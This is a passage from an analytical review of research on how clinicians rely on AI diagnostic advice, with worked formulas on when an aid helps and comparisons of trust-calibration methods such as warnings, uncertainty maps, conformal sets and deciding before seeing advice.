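Agreement deserves this much weight only if the software tends to detect what the dentist missed. The caries software found just 55% of the lesions, and about one in four of the surfaces it left unmarked had decay. When they used it, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 78% to 70% and the general dentists' from 72% to 64%. Each eight-point fall amounts to about 12 more missed surfaces out of the 152 with decay. These are errors of omission, since the dentists seem to have assumed that unmarked teeth were sound. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy did not change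 significantly.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms alone, then reviewed them four weeks later with AI output and their own first answers in view. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%, more often upwards than downwards. In about 15% of readings, only their confidence changed, an effect researchers would miss if they recorded only diagnoses. No group reviewed the images a second time without AI, so some of the changes may come from taking another look.

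The residents' categories also moved closer to those of two experts, so some of the added confidence was probably justified. The caries study is stronger evidence of a problem because it compared confidence in right and wrong answers.

Clinicians who doubt an AI's advice don't always reject it. The junior residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues rated their confidence in the wrong risk estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. They noticed some difference, but fewer than half of their management decisions were right when the estimate was wrong.

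### What planted errors can and cannot show

Researchers plant many errors to have enough to study. The advice was wrong in 30% of the last 40 mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, in a third of the intensive-care cases, and in half of the cases for physicians who received flawed ChatGPT advice. Such experiments can show how clinicians respond to an error, but an aid's effect on average accuracy also depends on how often it is wrong.

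Let a be clinicians' accuracy alone, r their accuracy with right advice and w their accuracy with wrong advice. If a share p of the advice is right, their accuracy with the aid is p × r + (1 − p) × w. The aid improves average accuracy when:

p > (a − w) / (r − w)

Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of cases when working alone, 95% when given right advice and 25% when given wrong advice. To improve their accuracy, the aid has to be right in more than (80 − 25) / (95 − 25), or about 79%, of cases. The table shows how the same clinicians would do with better and worse systems.

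| Advice that is right | Accuracy with the aid | Change from 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 65% | −15 |
| 70% | 74% | −6 |
| 79% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 88% | +8 |
| 95% | 91.5% | +11.5 |

These clinicians would do better without the aid if it were wrong as often as it was in the mammography experiment. If it were right 95% of the time, they would do much better with it, even though each error would mislead them just as easily. A hospital therefore can't conclude that an aid will do harm overall just because clinicians' accuracy drops sharply on planted errors.

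Real systems can also fall below the break-even point. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model for arm and hand X-rays. It had performed well on its test set but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations (57%) from an Australian hospital. Radiographers and students gave their own answers before seeing the model's. When the model was wrong, its feedback did not improve their accuracy.

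The formula assumes that clinicians working alone would do equally well on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong, which may not be true, as the ear images showed. Suppose clinicians alone are right in 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 83% of the others. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 25 points and right advice raises it by 12, so the break-even point is 25 / (25 + 12), or about 68%. An aid does less damage if its errors are mainly on cases clinicians would also have got wrong than if they are on easy cases. The voice assistant may be an example. Its main suggestion was right in only 62% of consultations, but doctors using it were more likely to have the correct diagnosis among their three answers.

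Clinicians may also follow wrong advice more often when errors are rare. People who see an error in every third case have a reason to stay alert, so experiments may underestimate how often they would follow a mistake made once in 20 cases. If clinicians' accuracy with wrong advice fell to 10%, a system that is right 95% of the time would still raise their average accuracy, to about 91%, but they would catch only one in ten of its errors.

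In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the findings of harm as signals that need confirmation, because they come from single studies or limited designs, and concludes that they don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That conclusion seems fair for the size of the harm in routine care. The evidence that wrong advice can change clinicians' decisions is stronger, because the X-ray and ChatGPT experiments both assigned wrong advice at random.

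Average accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose an aid spares 20 of 1,000 women a needless biopsy but leads radiologists to miss five more cancers. The radiologists would make 15 fewer errors overall, but the five women whose cancers were missed would be worse off.

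## What clinicians do when the advice is right

Clinicians who resist wrong advice often resist some right advice too, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment and the intensive-care physicians did. This under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because a doctor who dismisses a correct suggestion usually makes the same decision they would have made without the software. The patient is then no worse off than without it, but suffers an error that the software could have prevented.

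### Who is right in a disagreement

Suppose a doctor answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 90% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows what to expect in 100 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The doctor and the model disagree in 26 cases, and the model is right in 18 of those, or 69%. A doctor who always adopts the model's answer will be right in 90 cases. A doctor who could always tell which answer was correct would be right in 98, failing only where both are wrong. A doctor who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will be right in 85, which is better than working alone but worse than always adopting the model's answer.

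If d is the doctor's accuracy and m the model's, the general formula is:

share of disagreements in which the model is right = m(1 − d) / [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

The model is right in more than half of disagreements whenever m is greater than d. To do better than the model alone, a doctor has to be right in more than half of their overrides, but on average the doctor is right in only 31% of disagreements. Long experience is no reason to override, because the doctor's 80% accuracy already reflects it. The doctor has to know something about the particular case that the model's answer doesn't take into account. For instance, a model may report a new wrist fracture when the patient has told the doctor that he broke that wrist ten years ago. If the doctor has such knowledge in five of the 26 disagreements, overrides the model only in those, and is right in four, the score rises from 90 to 93.

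A strong sign on an image can also justify overriding the model. If doctors are right 95% of the time when they see that sign, and the model is still right 90% of the time, they will be right in 68% of disagreements. But this requires doctors to be right 95% of the time in such cases, not just to feel 95% sure.

In practice, the doctor's and the model's errors often overlap, as they did in the voice-assistant study. Suppose both are wrong in six cases instead of two, with the same overall accuracies. They will then disagree in only 18 cases, and the model will be right in 14 of them, or 78%. A doctor who always chose the right answer when they disagreed would get 94 cases right. Overlapping errors therefore make a random override more likely to be wrong and reduce how much the doctor can improve on the model's accuracy.

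### Trials of physicians with language models

In one randomized trial, access to a model that outscored physicians barely improved their own scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

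| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The estimated difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30). The second interval is wide because the model's result comes from three attempts at six cases.

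Under-reliance is one possible explanation, but the trial didn't record what physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so it can't show how often they saw a right answer and rejected it. The physicians may also have got worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did. The researchers gave it the whole case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds, while 29 of the 50 physicians used such models less than once a month, if at all. The scoring may have helped the model too, because missing entries earned no points and a physician who is short of time is more likely to leave boxes blank than software that fills in every one.

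The same research group had a better result with decisions about what to do after a diagnosis, such as whether to biopsy a lung mass at once or order more scans first. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial in which 46 doctors used a chatbot on five cases and 46 others used only internet searches and medical references. The chatbot alone outperformed the doctors without it, and the doctors who used it matched its score. They gained the benefit that the physicians in the diagnosis trial had missed, but they did not measurably improve on the chatbot's own performance.

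*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether physicians change their minds. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, saw a heart tracing, and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could revise. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

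Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most preferred a stress test within two or three days. Physicians therefore sometimes accept advice that contradicts them, even after committing to an answer.

But this was a single case, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI. The researchers told GPT-4 in words that the heart tracing was abnormal, while physicians had to spot a subtle change themselves. The researchers doubt this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same either way. When they repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, so physicians who followed it then could have kept the wrong answer.

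### Teams compared with their better member

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that, in these experiments, people working with AI did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

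The calculation above may explain the asymmetry. People who have formed an opinion tend to keep it. If the doctor is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, a doctor who never changes an answer still scores 90%, and recognizing even a few of their own mistakes raises that score. If the figures are reversed, a doctor who never changes an answer scores ten points below the model. Someone who is better than the model at a task is probably also better at noticing when the model is wrong.

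Despite these findings, AI assistance can help where the AI is better than the doctor. The doctor who tossed a coin did worse than the model but five points better than before. A clinic that can't legally or practically let software decide alone should compare assisted doctors with unassisted ones, not with AI alone.

### Over-reliance and aversion in one study

The same physicians can trust a model too much on some cases and too little on others. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, measured both with three physicians and 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks, that couldn't be answered without an image. For each case, a physician ranked answers from three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. The systems were OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

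The researchers counted an answer as trusted only if the physician ranked it first. Over-reliance meant ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion meant ranking a correct one second or third.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance, share of wrong answers | 23.9% (49) | 27.4% (67) |
| Aversion, share of correct answers | 4.6% (5) | 52.9% (37) |

The ranking overstates how often physicians rejected correct answers, because only one answer could come first. By this measure, they rejected more than half of the correct answers from the version of o3 without tools. But if both versions were right and the physician preferred the one that cited a guideline, ranking the other lower counted as aversion, even if the physician would gladly have followed it. The ranking also inflates over-reliance, because one answer had to come first even when all three were wrong.

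Physicians ranked the answer from o3 with tools as the most convincing in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of them (32%), although most of these physicians had also seen and approved its reasoning. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so these counts contain some error. The study didn't collect physicians' own diagnoses, so it can't show whether following o3 would have made them more or less accurate.

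### The case for AI alone

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working alone may soon provide better care than physicians who use it. They expect it to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. According to Medical Economics, they claim that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases. They draw on the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues to argue that, if AI is consistently better, a physician assigned to correct its errors will introduce more than they remove.

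They blame this partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they found this aversion in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and that it was strongest among experts.

The disagreement formula supports part of their reasoning. If the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 97% while the doctor's stays at 80%, the model will be right in 89% of disagreements instead of 69%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two could then improve on the model's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points, down from 8. As the model improves, the cases in which a doctor should override it become rarer and harder to find.

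Much of the evidence that models have reached this level comes from tests that put physicians at a disadvantage. A Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another comparison, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. A randomized trial in type 2 diabetes is closer to practice, though adjusting one drug by a measured value is a much narrower job than diagnosis. When a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses, patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

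Two of the four co-authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The oncologist Prasad replied that such conflicts are common in *JAMA*. He accepts that doctors who override AI could make outcomes worse.

### Written cases and real patients

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it receives "a curated set of facts", but he objects that patients often don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received the written cases.

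Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler answer in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the laypeople in the Oxford study were relaying someone else's symptoms. Some described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache, a mistake Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the patient would not have made. They also point to AMIE, a Google system that questioned actors playing patients. Expert physicians judged its questions about the main complaint favourably in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for human doctors. Their criticism of the Oxford study is reasonable, but actors work from a prepared case, so AMIE's result doesn't show how well it would question a confused or frightened patient.

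A reader who commented on Prasad's post offers another explanation for the result of the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. In a written case, an expert has already checked the facts, so the physician has nothing to correct. Real records contain old errors that doctors copy from note to note, and a model that relies on them may reason well from facts that don't describe the patient. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't test it.

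Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence against the objection is a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a chat and recommended treatment, and then a physician with access to its recommendations saw the patient. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians' final ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes what appears to be the same study as covering mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in virtual urgent care. In 21% of cases the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, so the comparison leaves out patients it might have handled badly. The physicians also may not always have read the AI's recommendations.

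Results from real emergency cases are more mixed. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview model diagnosed 76 patients in Boston from their triage notes. It gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. The blogger allenlimd notes in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap was no longer significant by the time of admission, when more test results were available. A much larger gap in the same study, 89% to 34%, came from a 22-item scoring scheme that favours long answers because it has no penalty for unnecessary tests.

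Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician quoted by Narang (2026), thinks models' performance on real clinical data is evidence that their diagnostic skill extends beyond written cases, but not that using them improves care. Ranji illustrates the difference in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* with a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where software based on a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it doesn't show how AI would have done alone.

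### Unequal harms and missing information

Some errors also do more harm than others, as in the example of needless biopsies and missed cancers. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lungs but the model predicts none. If the earlier figures apply, the doctor will be right 31% of the time, and a scan will be needless the other 69%. Ordering the scan is still the better choice if missing a clot does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a needless scan (0.69/0.31). When the model predicts a clot and the doctor doesn't suspect one, the same reasoning makes dismissing the warning even harder to justify.

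A doctor can therefore be right to override a model that is usually correct, as long as the override guards against the more serious harm. But this is a weak argument for keeping a doctor in charge, because developers could make the software just as cautious by lowering its threshold for recommending a scan.

A better argument is that doctors have information the model never receives. A doctor may notice that a patient is breathing badly, or know that the patient tends to miss follow-up visits, which makes waiting for another scan riskier. Either fact may be missing from the record. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, goes further and says that performing a diagnostic test does not amount to practising medicine.

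Whyte also objects that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay are unblinded simulations, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years. Better models alone would not remove the doctor's advantage in information, because a model can't use facts it never receives. Software that questions patients itself, as in the urgent-care study, could obtain some of those facts, such as whether a patient expects to keep the next appointment, but someone would still have to examine the patient's abdomen for tenderness.

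## Methods tested for calibrating clinicians' trust

Making clinicians more suspicious of a system leads them to reject some wrong answers they would have accepted, but also some right ones. A method calibrates trust only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice more than it reduces acceptance of right advice.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, a doctor and a model disagreed on 26, and the model was right on 18 of those. Suppose the doctor normally adopts the model's answer on 12 of the 18 cases where the model is right and on 6 of the 8 where it is wrong. The table compares two warnings, a general one that the model makes mistakes and one that appears mainly on doubtful cases.

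| | Right advice adopted (of 18) | Wrong advice adopted (of 8) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 12 | 6 | 86 |
| General warning | 6 | 3 | 83 |
| Warning on doubtful cases | 11 | 3 | 88 |

Both warnings halve the number of wrong answers the doctor adopts, but with the general warning the doctor makes more errors overall than with no warning. Measuring only over-reliance would therefore make the two warnings look equally good.

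### An accuracy statement and a traffic light

An earlier trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues found that wrong advice did harm even after participants had 20 hours of AI training. Their preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial of an on-screen warning with 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases.

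Half of the physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice. The others also saw its accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a coloured light that rated the advice for each case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself) each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85% and the models gave ratings of 95%, 90% and 60%, the average would be about 82% and the light would be red.

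Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped in the trial, although the interval includes quite small benefits.

The 7.6-point improvement is weaker evidence that the cues calibrated trust, because it combines cases with right and wrong advice. When half the advice is wrong, physicians can also score higher by becoming more suspicious of all advice. Suppose they are right 75% of the time when they decide for themselves, and follow 60% of the advice whether or not it is right. They will be right in 60% of cases. If a warning makes them follow only 40%, they will be right in 65%, though they are no better at recognising errors. If 90% of the advice were right, the same warning would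 lower their accuracy from 84% to 81%.

The accuracy statement is the same for every case, so it can change how much physicians trust ChatGPT in general, but only the light can help them tell a wrong answer from a right one. No group saw just one of the cues, so the trial can't show which of them produced the gain. The researchers planned to compare cases with different colours of light. That comparison would be most informative if it included correct advice with a red light, because a physician who rejects such advice loses a correct answer.

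It is also unclear how well the light would work on a model's own mistakes. A planted error contradicts what the model would normally write, so GPT-5.1 may detect it easily. It is less likely to flag an error it made itself, and the other two models may make the same error if they were trained on similar text.

### Confidence scores and uncertainty maps

A simpler way to warn clinicians about doubtful cases is to show them the model's confidence in each answer, so they can follow the confident answers and check the rest. This can catch only errors made with low confidence, and the brain-scan network described earlier made most of its errors with high confidence.

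People can learn to use an informative confidence score, as participants did in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but they were members of the public who received immediate feedback. Results with clinicians are mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, the explanation or display improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance, so at least seven studies reported both kinds of result. These counts don't separate confidence scores from explanations.

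Software can show which parts of an image it is uncertain about. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine. They ran five networks 30 times each with Monte Carlo dropout and coloured the places where the 150 predictions were most uncertain. The software misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of patients with the lowest average uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest.

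Nine physicians then assessed 30 scans, half with the uncertainty map and half without.

| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time (seconds) | 45.2 | 38.6 |

Higher trust, which Duan and colleagues treat as a benefit, is not necessarily better calibrated. They chose the scans so that a third had good outlines, a third middling ones and a third poor ones, and in five the software had obviously failed. A useful map should raise trust in the good outlines and lower it in the failures. The average trust of 3.8 could come from 2.0 in the five failures and about 4.2 in the other 25 scans, which would be good calibration. It could equally come from 3.8 in both groups, which would mean that the map had made physicians more trusting without helping them notice failures.

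The map marked the faulty region in four of the five failures, so physicians had a chance to notice most of them. But the study measured ratings and review time, not whether physicians corrected the outlines. Physicians may have finished sooner because the map directed them to the right place, or because it reassured them and they looked less carefully. They also rated the quality of the outlines higher with the map, although the map doesn't change the outline. Trust rose most among residents, by 0.9 points. This may help if they had trusted good outlines too little, but it may be dangerous if they are the least able to spot bad ones. The difference between levels of seniority is also uncertain, because the study had only three physicians at each level.

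Clinicians may care more about why a prediction is uncertain than about how uncertain it is. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) showed five critical-care clinicians three sketches of a display for a model that predicts cardiac arrest. All five said they would check the patient if the predicted risk rose, however uncertain the score was. Four said they paid less attention to a model when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off the patient.

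A display that named the missing measurement would give such a clinician something to check at the bedside. This seems more promising than a wider error band, but the interviews recorded clinicians' opinions of sketches, not their decisions. Clinicians may also prefer a format that does not make them think about uncertainty. All five clinicians at first preferred a conventional display of the score and its error, but when they discussed what they would do for the patient, that sketch mainly led them to talk about the score alone.

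### Sets of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction instead shows the clinician a set of diagnoses, which is larger when the model is less certain. A single diagnosis suggests that the answer is fairly safe, while a set of four signals a need to investigate further.

Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, had 62 cardiologists read heart tracings with simulated AI advice, given either as a single answer or as a set of possible answers. Accuracy was higher with sets, particularly on complex cases (by 0.53 standard deviations) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (by 0.67). Both effects are medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb.

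A list of three diagnoses contains the right one more often than a single diagnosis does, so cardiologists with sets may have done better because they had better advice, without becoming any better at judging it. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison with a randomized trial in which some people saw conformal sets and others saw fixed-size sets with the same guarantee of containing the right answer. People with conformal sets were more accurate, which suggests that the changing size of the sets helped. But the participants were not clinicians and the tasks were not medical decisions.

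Neither result shows what people do when the right answer is missing from the set, which happens in about one case in ten with a 90% guarantee. A clinician who always chooses from the set will be wrong in all of those cases. The radiologists often adopted a wrong first diagnosis from GPT-4's lists of five, which suggests that this is a real danger.

A set also leaves out information that a clinician could use. In the earlier example, the set contained pneumonia (45%) and heart failure (35%) but not a blood clot (20%). The clinician would not see that pneumonia was more likely than heart failure, or that there was a one-in-five chance of a clot, which is reason enough for a scan. Showing all three probabilities would avoid both problems if the probabilities were accurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares the two displays in theory and notes that it is still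 unclear how sets affect people's decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

In practice, conformal sets can also include diagnoses that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the categories several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true category but often included unlikely ones too. A specialist can ignore an absurd option but may then doubt the rest of the set, while a less experienced clinician may order a test to rule it out.

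### Deciding before seeing the advice

All of these displays add information to the advice. Another approach is to withhold the advice until doctors have committed to a diagnosis. A wrong suggestion then can't direct their attention from the start, and the advice works as a second opinion.

Requiring a decision first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking and makes a person reason through the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, a pause before a final diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment with lay participants. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked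 the most effective ones least.

The most direct test with clinicians did not confirm the benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60%, then 50% and finally zero.

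Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference overall. In the last ten trials, where all of the AI's advice was wrong, participants who decided first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. The group that decided first therefore ended up with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, and the other group 35%. Participants would have made some of these errors without the AI.

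This may be because people who decide first see every disagreement with the AI. As the AI got worse, participants became less confident in their unassisted answers, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% made participants doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

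If that explanation is right, showing a system's accuracy on the screen can do harm once the system performs worse than it did in testing. The benchmark accuracy in the traffic-light trial would carry the same risk, since a model may do much better on test questions than on a hospital's patients.

The experiment tested an unusually extreme failure, in which the system was wrong ten times in a row. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, to give participants another sign of a fault. This mismatch may have affected the two groups differently. Each group also had only 24 people, so the reversal in that block needs to be confirmed before anyone concludes that deciding first is harmful.

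The opposite risk is that people who have committed to an answer will keep it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* showed this risk by recording dermatologists' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI's advice.

| First diagnosis and advice | Decisions | Changed to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
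| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 (14.4%) |

The dermatologists resisted most of the wrong advice and even more of the right advice. They corrected 139 errors and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 correct diagnoses. Following the AI in all of these disagreements would have gained 815. They therefore seem to have resisted wrong advice more because they were reluctant to change their answers than because they could detect errors. No group saw the advice before deciding, so the study doesn't show whether deciding first caused this reluctance. The dermatologists may instead have distrusted the system. On average, they trusted it less than lay people had trusted an AI in an earlier experiment on dating works of art.

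*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found a similar reluctance when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Compared with when they made mistakes, participants who had decided before seeing the AI's advice felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they switched to the AI's correct answer. If clinicians react the same way, their confidence will be a poor guide to whether they were right to change their minds.

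Being forced to think first also takes effort, and people may try to save effort elsewhere. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote answers based on documents, with AI drafts that sometimes contained fabrications. Making them write their own answer first did not stop the fabrications from lowering the quality of their work. When they didn't have to answer first, they relied on the AI more, possibly to make up for the extra effort. The study recommends requiring people to answer first only when the AI doesn't show high confidence. That would save time, but people would not have to think first when the AI is confident but wrong.

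### Practice cases and training

Clinicians could instead learn a system's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. In a practice session, they judge past cases with the system's advice and find out immediately whether the advice was right, rather than waiting a long time for outcomes. The trainer can also choose cases that clinicians would rarely meet by chance. If a system is wrong in 5% of cases, 20 randomly chosen cases will include no errors about 36% of the time, but a trainer can choose 20 cases that include 10 errors.

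Such practice should help most when the errors follow a pattern that clinicians can see. For example, most of the brain-scan network's errors were gliomas that it misclassified as meningiomas. A radiologist who had practised on those scans might learn to check a "meningioma" answer with particular care when the tumour looked atypical. Practice can't help in the same way with errors that look like correct answers, and a software update may make the lesson out of date.

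Clinicians who see many errors in a training session can also come to think the system is worse than it is. Strong and colleagues cite studies in which trust fell sharply after people saw errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Trainers would therefore have to tell clinicians how common errors are in routine use, and test afterwards whether they still accept correct advice.

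The studies by Vinas and colleagues and by Choudhury and colleagues showed that feedback alone doesn't guarantee learning. Nobody in either study pointed out a pattern in the errors. Vinas and colleagues think their physicians probably assumed the AI was validated, although nobody had told them it was. A trainer could correct that assumption at the start.

General courses in AI literacy aim only to teach clinicians that models make mistakes and how to evaluate an answer. The traffic-light trial's registration required at least ten hours of such training. Both groups had it, so the 7.6-point gain was in addition to any effect of the training. Training on a particular tool may help more. Strong and colleagues report better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance, especially among novices, in studies with targeted training on the tool, its explanations and its uncertainty. These studies differed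 in many other ways, so the training may not be the reason.

Some medical schools are trying to calibrate trust in AI before students become clinicians. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built into a diagnostic exercise. According to the paper, there has been little research on automation bias at this stage of training.

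### How few studies measure calibration

The main experiments above differ in what they compared, which limits what they can show about calibration.

| Study | Method | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Accuracy statement and traffic light | 72 physicians | With or without both cues | Score 7.6 points higher with cues |
| Duan and colleagues | Uncertainty maps | 9 physicians | With and without maps | Trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 |
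| Folgado and colleagues | Sets of diagnoses | 62 cardiologists | Set or single answer | More accurate with sets |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Conformal sets | Not clinicians | Varying or fixed set size | More accurate with varying size |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Deciding first | 30 physicians, 18 students | Before or after the advice | No overall benefit |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | Deciding first | Dermatologists | No comparison group | Adopted 10% of right and 14% of wrong advice that contradicted them |

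Only the last result in the table distinguishes right from wrong advice case by case, and that study had no control group. None of the results therefore shows that a method leads clinicians to accept fewer wrong answers without an equal loss of right ones. The methods may still achieve this. The traffic light may well do so, since it is the only one that raised physicians' scores in a trial with planted errors.

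The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 28 studies reported increased trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, but only six measured calibration.

Sample size is probably part of the reason. Suppose a method lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial needs the following number of decisions about wrong advice in each group:

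n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167

The traffic-light trial had about 36 physicians in each group and three wrong recommendations per physician, or about 108 decisions with wrong advice per group. Some physicians may not have opened the advice. Decisions by the same physician also tend to be similar, which raises the number of decisions needed. In routine use of a system that is wrong 5% of the time, each group would have to make more than 3,300 decisions to include 167 with wrong advice, and someone would have to establish the right answer for every decision.

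## Letting a rule decide which cases the clinician judges

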